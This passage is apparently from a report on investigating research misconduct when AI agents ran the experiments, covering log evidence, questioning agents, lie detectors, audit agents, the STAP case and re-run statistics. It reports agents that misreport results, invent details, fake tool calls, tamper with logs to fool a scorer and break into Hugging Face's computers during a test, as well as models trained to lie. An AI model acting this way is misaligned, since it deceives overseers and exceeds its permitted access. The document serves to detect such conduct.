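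A claim has to be compared with the model's last judgment before it, because a model may write that an experiment failed, rerun it successfully, and correctly report a success. If the original reasoning is missing or does not mention the experiment, Xiao and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

The table lists the evidence that would point to each cause.

| Cause | What the records would show | Example |
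|---|---|---|
| Lost information | The result is in the full log but not in the text the model received when it wrote the report | A summary of the log leaves out a crash |
| Plausible story | Nothing the model received supports the detail, and it did not look the detail up | o3's description of running code |
| Misstatement of a known result | The model received the result and noted it correctly, then reported something different | Reasoning that mentions a crash, followed by a report of success |

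The most useful record is the exact text the model received when it wrote its final report. The full session log may contain results that the software had already removed from the model's context, so an investigator should secure the software's settings and any summaries it made as well as the log. With these, the investigator can often tell whether the model could have known the answer.

Lost information and a plausible story often occur together. The missing text explains why o3 could not describe its earlier reasoning, but not why it claimed to own a laptop, since a model that lacks information can report the gap. An investigator should therefore accept lost information as an explanation for ignorance but not for invented detail.

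Some claims start from a real observation and are stated with more certainty as they pass between agents. Yang and colleagues describe an agent trying to work out why a program played no sound. A subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The main agent then reported as fact that the component did not carry audio, although no test had isolated it as the cause. Comparing the two messages shows that the main agent dropped the uncertainty.

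Investigators can also test the explanation by repeating the final step. Xiao and colleagues suggest varying how the software keeps or summarises a failed result while leaving the model unchanged. Suppose an agent falsely reported success after a summary left out a crash. An investigator could have the same model write the report twenty times from the original summary and twenty times from one that includes the crash. If it claimed success 15 times with the original summary and once with the corrected one, the omission probably caused the false report. If it claimed success about equally often with both, including the crash would not have solved the problem.

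Such a test requires the original model version, and it shows what the model tends to do rather than what it did in the original run. If the model gives false reports in a quarter of attempts even with the crash in view, an investigator would still need the original reasoning to tell whether the original report was a misstatement or a failure to take the crash into account.

The published tests differ in how well they separate these causes. In OverclaimBench, an overclaim contradicts evidence in the agent's own context, so lost information is an unlikely explanation in most cases. But Smyth and colleagues chose not to infer intent, and a model could have assumed, without checking, that it had read everything. The InnovationEval logs come closer to showing that agents misstated something they knew, because the agents had written about the selection themselves.

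Even so, leaving out the selection would not count as an honesty bug, because Xiao and colleagues restrict the term to explicit claims, which are easier than omissions to compare with a judgment. Part 93 has no such restriction, so an institution could still investigate the person who published an agent's selected results.

All these comparisons assume that the log is genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs and experimented with tampering with those logs. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. This is a practical reason to compare the log with records the agent does not control.

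## Questioning an agent and checking it against other agents

To question an AI research agent, an investigator runs the model again on a text that somebody has chosen. The answer depends on the text, the model version and the wording of the question. An investigator can control all three, which is impossible with a human witness. But the answers are still self-reports, and agents often misdescribe their work even when nobody has accused them of anything.

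### Choosing whom to ask

When a user adds a message to an existing session, the software normally sends the model the session's saved text followed by the new message. A copy of the session, run on the same model version with the same settings, can therefore draw on the same information as the original. The investigator should preserve the original and question copies, just as a committee copies a hard drive before searching it. Questioning the original would add new text to the evidence, and an agent that still had its tools could change files while answering.

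| Whom to ask | What it can draw on | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Original session | The text still in its context | Anything the software has removed |
| Copy of the session | The same text | Anything the software has removed |
| Fresh instance, given only the files | Code, settings, results and paper | Reasoning and events that left no file |
| Different model, given the files and log | Everything in those records | The first model's reasons, unless the log contains them |

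The investigator can also question a copy of the agent from an earlier point in its work, for instance just before it began writing the paper, and ask what the results were. The answer then can't depend on what the paper later claimed. The investigator can put each question to a new copy, so that earlier questions don't influence the answer.

A fresh instance of the same model is more like an outside expert reading the files than a witness. It can find a missing result, but it can only guess why the agent dropped an experiment. A different model has the same limitation, though it is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

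Sometimes the original model is no longer available to question. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the investigators could read its past reasoning but could not question it. They could have given a saved session to another model, but the answers would have been that model's interpretation of the log.

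The investigators also lost the chance to run experiments on the model. *Why did my model do that?*, a post on diagnosing model behaviour, recommends first reading the chain of thought for possible explanations, then testing them by changing the prompt or the environment. It reports that such tests were the most effective way to verify an explanation, although it can be hard to tell what a change to the prompt actually altered.

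Anthropic revised its diagnosis of several cybersecurity incidents after investigating further, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Its July account relied on what Claude had written in its chain of thought. For the September account, Anthropic also reran the model from points in the saved transcripts and examined its internal activity. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone. Rerunning or examining a model requires access to it, so an institution that opens a case should ask the provider at once to keep the model version available.

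### How to ask

The investigator can question each copy as follows:

1. Ask for an account before revealing the discrepancy. A question that mentions a missing run suggests the answer, as it would to a guilty researcher. The investigator cannot hide a log that is already in the session's context, but can withhold the committee's findings. It helps to ask once with the agent's tools switched off and once with read-only access to the files. If only the second answer is right, the model had probably lost the information or failed to use it.
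2. Ask for a file and a line number. A request to describe the experiment invites a fluent account of how such experiments usually go. If the agent instead names the line that contains a result, the investigator can open the file and look. An agent can invent a file name too, but this is easy to discover.
3. Ask neutral questions in several wordings. "How many seeds finished?", "Did all ten seeds finish?" and "Did any seed fail?" should produce consistent answers. If the answer changes with the wording, the committee should not rely on any version of it.
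4. Compare every answer with the records, including answers that clear the agent.

Neutral wording matters because language models tend to agree with the person questioning them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants. Suggesting a wrong answer reduced a model's accuracy by up to 27%. The researchers also challenged correct answers by saying they didn't think the answer was right and asking if the model was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

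If a model confesses to an error 98% of the time when it was right, its confession is almost no evidence that it was wrong. Even if it always confessed when it was wrong, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.98, about 1.02. Newer models may resist pressure better, but researchers still allow for false confessions. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, asked models whether they had just lied. When preparing data to train a lie detector, the team discarded cases in which an honest model said it had lied.

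An accusatory question also assumes a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action does not prove bad intent, because closer investigation of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a paper reports an average accuracy of 71.3% over ten random seeds, but the agent ran only nine. The investigator asks the first two questions below with the agent's tools switched off and the other two with read-only access.

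| Question | Agent's answer | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| How many seeds does the average cover? | Ten, numbered 0 to 9. | Nine result files, with none for seed 7 |
| Which lines give the accuracy for each seed? | Lines 2 to 11 of the summary file. | A summary file that ends at line 10 |
| Please list the results folder. How many seeds finished? | Nine. There is no file for seed 7. | The same nine files |
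| Where does the session log mention seed 7? | Line 4,112, where the run stopped because it ran out of memory. I overlooked this when I wrote the paper. | The memory error at line 4,112, and no mention of it in the reasoning that preceded the paper |

The committee can establish from the files how many seeds finished, without relying on the agent's admission. The agent's claim that it overlooked the crash has weaker support. Its recorded reasoning doesn't mention the crash, which is consistent with the claim, but a chain of thought can omit things. Xiao and colleagues also warn that a later answer may reflect a revised judgment, so it is only indirect evidence of what the model judged when it wrote the paper.

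The investigator should also recalculate the average. If the nine accuracies add up to 641.7, their average is 71.3%, and the paper gives the right average but the wrong number of seeds. If the paper had reported 71.5% over ten seeds, the total would have to be about 715, which would require a tenth result of about 73.3%. The investigator would need to find out where that result came from.

### Detecting lies with follow-up questions

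*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for detecting a model's lies from its answers to unrelated questions. After a suspected lie, the investigator asks a fixed set of yes-or-no questions and records how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" on each. A program trained on known lies and honest answers then classifies the pattern. Cooney and colleagues report that, in the original study, the method rated a goal-directed lie as more suspicious than an honest answer about 76% of the time.

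Cooney and colleagues tested whether this still works on newer models and on lies a model learned in training. They also asked the model directly whether it had lied, and built a detector that examines its internal activity as it produces the "yes" or "no" and ignores the answer itself.

The team first instructed models to lie in response to trivia questions they could answer correctly. They then trained 13 models to hide something. One had learned to assume that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but when asked about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. Its chain of thought mentioned both the belief and the plan to deny it. The researchers kept only false answers where the reasoning contained such evidence, because a model that has merely learned to repeat a false sentence may not be lying.

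The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers judged honest. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Method | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Internal activity when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The unrelated questions did no better than guessing on trained lies. They also scored close to chance when the researchers put the hidden belief about gender in the model's instructions, so the problem may have been the type of lie. The direct question did well there, scoring 0.85, which suggests that training made those lies harder for it to detect. A score of 0.65 could mean, for example, that a detector caught 40% of lies and cleared 90% of honest answers.

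A language model that read the full transcript, including the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. The trained models were also all versions of two closely related models, and none had learned to evade the detectors.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they might still help an investigator decide what to check. The detectors are also hard to use, because the direct-question detector needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company may not provide, and the researchers had to train both follow-up detectors separately for each model. The detectors are not designed to find honest mistakes, such as a number the agent has misattributed without noticing.

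### Why agreeing copies are weak corroboration

Ten copies of an agent may all confirm that an experiment used ten seeds, but they are not ten independent witnesses, because they run on the same model and read the same text. If a summary in that text omits a crashed run, it misleads every copy.

A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much such agreement is worth. Suppose that n witnesses each estimate a quantity, that their errors have the same variance σ², and that any two witnesses' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is

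σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent witnesses, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of witnesses:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten witnesses count as ten if r is 0, but as about 1.1 if r is 0.9, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) = 10/9.1. Adding copies barely helps when r is 0.9, since even a hundred would count as 1.11.

The value of 0.9 is an assumption, but an investigator could estimate r by giving two copies 100 similar questions with known answers. Suppose each copy gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4 questions. If both are wrong on 18, r is (0.18 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.875.

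Correlation greatly weakens combined evidence. If each witness's statement had a likelihood ratio of 2, ten independent witnesses would have a combined ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. Counting the ten copies as 1.1 witnesses gives a ratio of about 2.1. This is only a rough guide because the formula applies to averages of estimates, not yes-or-no testimony.

Different models should make less similar errors than copies of the same model. If the correlation between their errors were 0.3, ten models would count as about 2.7 independent witnesses. But if they all rely on the same faulty file, their errors could still be highly correlated. A cloud company's job record would be better corroboration than ten more models reading the agent's summary.

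Copies of an agent are more useful when their answers disagree, because disagreement gives the investigator a reason to look for the source. The copies should all give the same value if it is in the session's text, but an invented detail may vary between them.

### Auditing a report with other agents

Agents can also check a report against records they did not create. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, built mainly at Stanford University, that saves its state after every query. Each saved state includes the agents' messages, the intermediate results and the report so far, while version-control software tracks the code and data. A separate audit agent can search all of this, and its read-only form has no tools for writing or editing files.

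The researchers tested such auditors on reports from DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent run in a loop. All three had worked on the same task, classifying stars whose brightness varies. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, changing a sample size or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditors, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

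Queen and colleagues scored the auditors with F1, which combines the share of altered claims an auditor found with the share of its accusations that were correct. A perfect score is 1. When given DiscoveryAgent's records, the strongest auditor model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 0.965. It scored lower with the other systems' records, and weaker auditor models lost more accuracy on those records than on DiscoveryAgent's.

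Given only the report and no records, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.268 on the DiscoveryAgent report, 0.135 on the Kosmos report and 0.315 on the coding agent's. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so it probably missed most of the altered claims.

The errors that auditors missed show why the organisation of the records matters. In one Kosmos report, the researchers had changed the reported rate at which a classifier confused two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. Only 5 of 9 auditors noticed, because the correct figure was in a notebook's output rather than the main results table. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the same data was used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was spread across separate experiments.

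These two misses also show the limits of using more copies of the same model. Running a few more auditors would probably help when about half of them find an error, but if every auditor misses it for the same reason, more copies may all miss it too. To find deleted caveats, an investigator could instead list every warning and failed check in the records, then see whether the paper mentions each one.

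The team that built DiscoveryAgent also designed the test. The altered claims differed in difficulty from system to system, but DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after the team adjusted for this. A high score shows only that the auditor could match a report to its records, which may be false.

Queen and colleagues also asked eight people to find errors in an altered research paper within an hour. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the saved records and an audit agent. The second group found an average of 3.5 of the 36 inserted errors each, or about 10%, compared with 0.25 for the first. The study was small, and because the first group could not use any AI tools, it does not show how much of the difference came from the organised records rather than from AI help.

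People can also correct an audit agent. When one agent reported a numerical error, a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted the claim, and the agent withdrew it. Models also withdraw correct claims under pressure, so an investigator should check the figure before accepting such a retraction.

### Agents that worked on the same project

Other agents on a project are the nearest counterpart to a researcher's colleagues. One agent may have run the experiments while another wrote the paper, and each has its own session log. The investigator should first establish what each agent received. In DiscoveryAgent, for example, a directing agent sends tasks to a coding agent, which writes and runs the code and returns only a short summary. The directing agent can report what the summary contained, but only the coding agent's session log would show a crash that the summary left out.

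The investigator should then question a copy of each session separately, without revealing the other agents' answers, and ask only about work that the agent handled. Unlike a doctoral student, an agent does not need a reference from the accused. But it may have accepted a false statement from another agent, and if both run on the same model, their agreement is weak corroboration. Messages exchanged during the project are better evidence than later answers, because the agents wrote them before anyone asked about the disputed result.

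METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident relied mainly on such messages and on the agents' session transcripts. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared, and about 1,300 session transcripts that included the models' original reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, which let them compare what an agent told others with its reasoning at the time. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data.

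To check whether transcripts were missing, they randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so the collection contained only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the message board. A misconduct committee could do the same by picking numbers from a paper at random and checking whether it has a record of the session that produced each one.

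The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they assigned much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had described a harmful change to some software as harmless, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

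About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that their analysis agents had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also could not rule out that some agents had altered their own logs without leaving a trace. A committee that uses AI to read a long log should use a different model from the accused agent's where it can, and have a person read the original passages behind any finding.

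The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation of these questions to take weeks or months. Anthropic has since agreed to a METR inquiry into its own cybersecurity incidents, which will initially last eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could help show whether the behaviour was unusual, and Anthropic's employees will be allowed to share confidential information.

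## Re-running the work and reaching a finding

An institution can ask an accused researcher to repeat a disputed experiment under supervision. Success would support the scientific claim, but failure does not prove that the original data were false. The same limitation applies when an investigator re-runs an agent's code, though this is usually much cheaper than repeating a lab experiment.

### The STAP cell case

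In January 2014, Haruko Obokata of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and colleagues there and at Harvard published two papers in *Nature*. They claimed that a brief acid bath could turn ordinary mouse cells into pluripotent cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. They called the effect STAP, for stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency. Readers soon noticed irregularities in the papers, and other laboratories could not reproduce the results.

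A committee set up by RIKEN examined six items and judged two of them to be misconduct, according to its *Report on STAP Cell Research Paper Investigation* (2014), published on 1 April. Both concerned images that Obokata had manipulated or fabricated. The committee declined to say whether STAP cells existed, according to The Japan Times' *High profile stem cell papers contain fraudulent parts* (2014). It did not need to decide that to find misconduct, because an image can be false even if the effect is real.

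RIKEN then invited Obokata to take part in its attempts to reproduce the effect. Its *Update regarding the STAP cell issue* (2014) acknowledged that this decision was controversial. Her supervisor, Shinichi Aizawa, reported in *Results of an attempt to reproduce the STAP phenomenon* (2016) that she worked from July to November in designated rooms with new materials and instruments. She prepared clumps of cells and examined them under a microscope, but other team members did all the later analyses. Expert witnesses watched the formal experiments. Obokata also did preliminary experiments unsupervised, and the results were not significantly different.

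The main test used mouse cells that carried a gene for a green fluorescent protein. Specialists injected pieces of the clumps into 1,051 early embryos and transferred them to foster mothers. If the cells were pluripotent, green cells should have appeared throughout the embryos. The team recovered 591 embryos and found no significant contribution from the injected cells in any of them. If the method had worked in even 1% of embryos, and the embryos were independent, the chance of 591 failures would have been 0.99^591, or about 0.3%.

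This is strong evidence that the cells Obokata made in 2014 could not do what the papers claimed, but those cells may have differed from the earlier ones. Green clumps appeared about a tenth as often as in the original work, and the team could not tell whether the glow came from the inserted gene or from the cells' natural fluorescence. The team used a different line of mice and worked without advice from Teruhiko Wakayama, who had done the embryo experiments for the papers. Aizawa could not rule out that the conditions differed from the best ones for producing STAP cells. Hitoshi Niwa, a co-author of the original papers, made a separate attempt that also failed.

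A failed repetition can result from fabrication, accidental contamination or a technique that works only under particular conditions. A second RIKEN committee learned more from stored samples. *Mystery Lingers Over STAP “Acid Bath” Stem Cells* (Fox, 2015) quotes the committee's conclusion that three supposed STAP stem cell lines came from three existing lines of embryonic stem cells. Embryonic stem cells are already pluripotent, so their presence could explain the original results without any effect from the acid.

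Even this did not show who had mixed the cells or why. The investigators found it hard to imagine that three separate cell lines had got in by accident, but they could not be certain that anyone had added them deliberately, according to a *Nature* report cited in Grens's *Contaminants Could've Accounted for STAP*. The committee could not prove that Obokata had mixed the cells.

The committee did find two more cases of fabrication, using records and an interview. One figure showed how fast the cells multiplied, but the committee received no cell counts and learned from Obokata that she had drawn the figure without counting the cells. The other showed chemical marks on the cells' DNA. The committee could not reproduce it from the stored sequencing data, and learned from interviewing her that she had selected the data deliberately. None of the four findings against her depended on her failure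 to repeat the experiment.

### What a re-run of an agent's code can show

An investigator can often repeat an agent's experiment by copying its working directory and running the code. The re-run tests whether the same code, data and settings produce a number close to the reported one. It does not show that the reported number came from the original run.

A re-run that matches the paper exactly can still mislead, because the agent may have edited the code after writing the paper, or the code may never have measured anything. For example, the code behind the conference paper that reported success rates by adding random noise to 0.85 would produce a similar figure every time. The investigator should therefore read the code before running it and use the version saved when the original run began.

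A mismatch is also ambiguous, because a new random seed normally changes the score a little. Even with the same seed, a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

If the original run saved its predictions, the investigator should score those first. Scoring takes seconds, whereas retraining a large model could cost thousands of dollars and would only produce a new result to compare with the old one.

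### A worked example

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 84.1% from one run, but the predictions and the random seed are missing. The investigator runs the code five times with different seeds. The scores average 81.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.

The comparison has to allow for the normal variation of a single run and for the uncertainty in an average of only five. The prediction standard error combines the two:

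0.6 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.66

The reported score is 84.1 − 81.0 = 3.1 points above the average, and 3.1/0.66 is about 4.7 prediction standard errors. If the investigator knew the true standard deviation, a score this high would occur less than once in 500,000 runs. But the investigator estimated it from only five runs, so the right comparison is a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a probability of about one in 220. The score is still very unlikely to be from an ordinary run of this code, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the standard deviation were known.

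The agent might have tried many seeds and reported the best. The highest of 20 scores from a bell curve lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the best of 20 runs should be near 81.0 + 1.87 × 0.6 = 82.1%. Even the best of 1,000 would be near 82.9%.

For the best of 20 runs to average 84.1%, the true standard deviation would have to be about 1.7 points, nearly three times the measured one. If it were that large, five runs would vary as little as these did only about 3% of the time. Choosing the best seed is therefore a poor explanation, though another 15 re-runs would test it more firmly.

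Several innocent explanations remain, and the investigator can check each:

- **The software has changed.** A newer program library may use different default settings. Installing the versions from the original run would test this.
- **The data have changed.** The publisher may have corrected or reordered the dataset. A saved hash would show whether the files are the same.
- **The code or settings have changed.** The agent may have shortened the training after the reported run to save time. Version-control records and the session log may contain the earlier values.
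- **The number belongs to something else.** It may be the accuracy on the validation data (used to choose between versions of a model) or the score of another method.

The investigator should change one thing at a time. If restoring the old library brings the average back to 84%, the discrepancy has an innocent cause. If none of these changes restores the 84% figure, the investigator has ruled out some explanations but has not shown that anyone invented it.

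### Combining records, testimony and re-runs

The preponderance standard applies to the evidence as a whole, so a committee can make a finding even if no single piece of evidence would be enough. To continue the example, suppose the committee considers three explanations for the 84.1% and starts with the probabilities in the table's first column. It then learns three things:

1. With the original software and data restored, the re-runs still average 81.0%. The committee thinks this has a 20% chance of happening if the score came from a run under different conditions, and a 90% chance under either of the other explanations.
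2. The result files match the cloud company's bills run for run, and none contains an accuracy of 84.1%. The chance of this is 80% if no run produced the number and 5% otherwise.
3. A colleague recalls that the researcher told the agent to fill the results table with target figures while the runs were under way. The log of that session is missing. The chance of such testimony is 60% if no run produced the number and 20% otherwise.

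Multiplying each starting probability by these chances, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the following.

| Explanation | At the start | After the re-runs | After the records | After the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run scored 84.1% under different conditions | 45% | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| The number belongs to another run or measure | 45% | 69% | 21% | 8% |
| No run produced the number | 10% | 15% | 74% | 90% |

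The re-runs raise the probability that no run produced the number by only five percentage points, from 10% to 15%, because they would give the same result if the agent had copied a real number from the wrong place. Most of the change in probability comes from the files and bills. All the inputs are invented, and real committees rarely assign such numbers, but the calculation shows which evidence helps distinguish between the explanations.

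As with the tests on Imanishi-Kari's notebooks, the pieces of evidence add up like this only if they are independent. If the colleague had inferred her account from the missing result file, her testimony would add almost nothing to the records.

The 90% is also not the probability of misconduct. People often put target figures in a draft, and the researcher may have forgotten to replace one. If the committee thinks he is as likely to have forgotten as to have known, it cannot find that he acted knowingly, even though it is fairly sure the number is false.

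### Numbers that nobody can verify

A committee may instead have only a number that it failed to trace. That failure proves little. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program to match numbers with result files, and most of the numbers it did not certify were traceable.

The program fails to certify about 65% of traceable numbers. Even if it never certified an unsupported number, a failure to certify would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.65, or about 1.5, which would raise a 20% suspicion that a number is unsupported to 28%. If ten uncertified numbers all come from the same badly labelled file, the ten failures are not independent evidence.

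A number that people cannot find after a manual search deserves more attention, but the agent may not have saved the calculation. One unverified number therefore cannot support a finding on its own. The committee needs positive evidence, such as a saved result that contradicts the paper or bills too low to include the claimed run.

### Whose state of mind counts

If the committee concludes that a false number was an honest error, it need not consider state of mind any further, according to guidance the Office of Research Integrity released in May 2026. Otherwise, it must decide whether the respondent acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

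Suppose the committee has established that no run produced the 84.1%. The researcher's state of mind would depend on facts such as these:

- He told the agent to keep the target figure whatever the runs showed. This would be strong evidence that he acted intentionally.
- The agent's final message said that no run had reached 84.1%, and he replied to it before submitting the paper. He probably acted knowingly.
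- He had caught the same agent inventing results a month earlier, but submitted its new paper without checking it. This looks reckless.
- He had seen no sign of trouble and never opened the result files. He was careless, but the evidence for recklessness is weak.

The last case is likely to be common and difficult. NIH, the largest of the agencies whose research the American rule covers, reminds researchers to confirm that information is accurate when they use AI (NIH, 2026). Submitting an agent's results without reading them may therefore depart from accepted practice, but that departure alone would not make it reckless.

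A committee could argue that the risk was well known, since 114 of the 135 submissions in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity gate. The researcher could reply that the guidance requires knowledge of a risk in the particular circumstances, and that nothing had gone wrong in his project. Without a specific warning, he has the better argument. An institution could make ignorance harder to claim by giving researchers an agent's known failure rates before they use it and recording that they received them.

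Supervisors in ordinary laboratories raise a similar problem. *Nature* and others may hold a senior author responsible for a paper's accuracy, but according to *Defining “recklessness” in research misconduct proceedings* (2023), recklessness is hardest to distinguish from negligence when the accused supervised the work. In the STAP case, the second committee wrote that Wakayama and another senior co-author, Yoshiki Sasai, bore "heavy responsibility" for overlooking the lack of data, but RIKEN's investigations cleared both of misconduct.

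An agent's log can contain what looks like evidence of its state of mind. For example, the agent may reason that no run reached 84.1%, then write a paper that reports that figure. The log shows that the model had the correct information, but not that it meant to deceive anyone, because a chain of thought may omit the real reason for an action.

The log also does not establish what the researcher knew. If a sentence appears on line 40,000, the committee would need evidence that he saw it, such as a reply that quotes it or a record that he opened that part of the log. A warning in the agent's final message is stronger evidence of what he knew, since he probably read it.

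The distinction matters because the respondent under Part 93 is an individual, so any finding is against a person and not the agent. Some policies explicitly cover work done through software. The University of Oregon's *Allegations of Research Misconduct/Research Integrity* includes misconduct committed "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI. Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* quotes similar wording from the National Science Foundation, another large American funder. Under such wording, a researcher can't escape responsibility merely because an agent typed the number, but the institution must still prove what the researcher intended or knew.

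A paper can therefore be false without anyone being guilty of misconduct. A journal can correct or retract a paper without waiting for a finding. *Nature* retracted the STAP papers in July 2014, months before RIKEN reported where the cells had come from.

### AI detection tools

On 14 August 2026, the Office of Research Integrity released guidance on generative AI. According to a summary on Mondaq, AI detection tools can provide leads but should not be the sole basis for a misconduct finding. A committee must examine the full record and determine whether the research took place as reported. The guidance sets no level of accuracy above which a tool's result would be enough on its own.

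An AI-text detector would help little in these cases, because everyone already knows that an agent wrote the paper. The dispute is over whether the experiments support it. Tools that check numbers against code are more relevant, but a committee should treat their output with caution too. LLM judges can give different verdicts on the same paper, so a finding that relied on one verdict could depend on which model the committee chose.

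The guidance also requires committees to have suitable scientific expertise and suggests they may need an AI specialist. It encourages researchers to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure may help their defence, but it does not rule out a finding of misconduct. A researcher who states that an agent ran the experiments can still be responsible for knowingly reporting false results.

### Reaching a decision

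The table applies these principles to the 84.1% figure. "Misreporting" means that the number is real but the paper misrepresents what it measures or how the researcher chose it, which can amount to falsification. To find that misreporting or fabrication was misconduct, the committee must also prove a person's state of mind and a significant departure from accepted practice. If the evidence leaves the matter unresolved, the institution has not met its burden of proof and cannot make a finding of misconduct.

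| What the files show | What the agent or researcher says | What the re-run shows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saved result of 84.1% from the described run, with an older software library | The library has changed since | 81.0% with the new library, 84.1% with the old | No false result; the paper may need to name the library version |
| 84.1% is the validation accuracy; the test accuracy was 81.0% | The agent copied the wrong column, and no message or draft suggests that anyone noticed | About 81.0% on the test data | Error |
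| 84.1% came from an easier dataset, and an email shows that the researcher knew | The researcher says the difference was unimportant | About 81.0% on the dataset named in the paper | Misreporting |
| Complete records with no run at 84.1%, and an instruction to keep the target figure | The researcher describes a run that the bills rule out | About 81.0% | Fabrication |
| Code that prints 84.1% without testing a model, and a message in which the researcher approves it | The researcher describes a real experiment | 84.1% every time | Fabrication |
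| No result files or logs, because a temporary machine erased them before the complaint | A plausible account that nobody can check | About 81.0% | Unresolved |
| No result files or logs from the original run | The researcher says the run took place | About 84% | Unresolved as to the original run, though the scientific claim has support |
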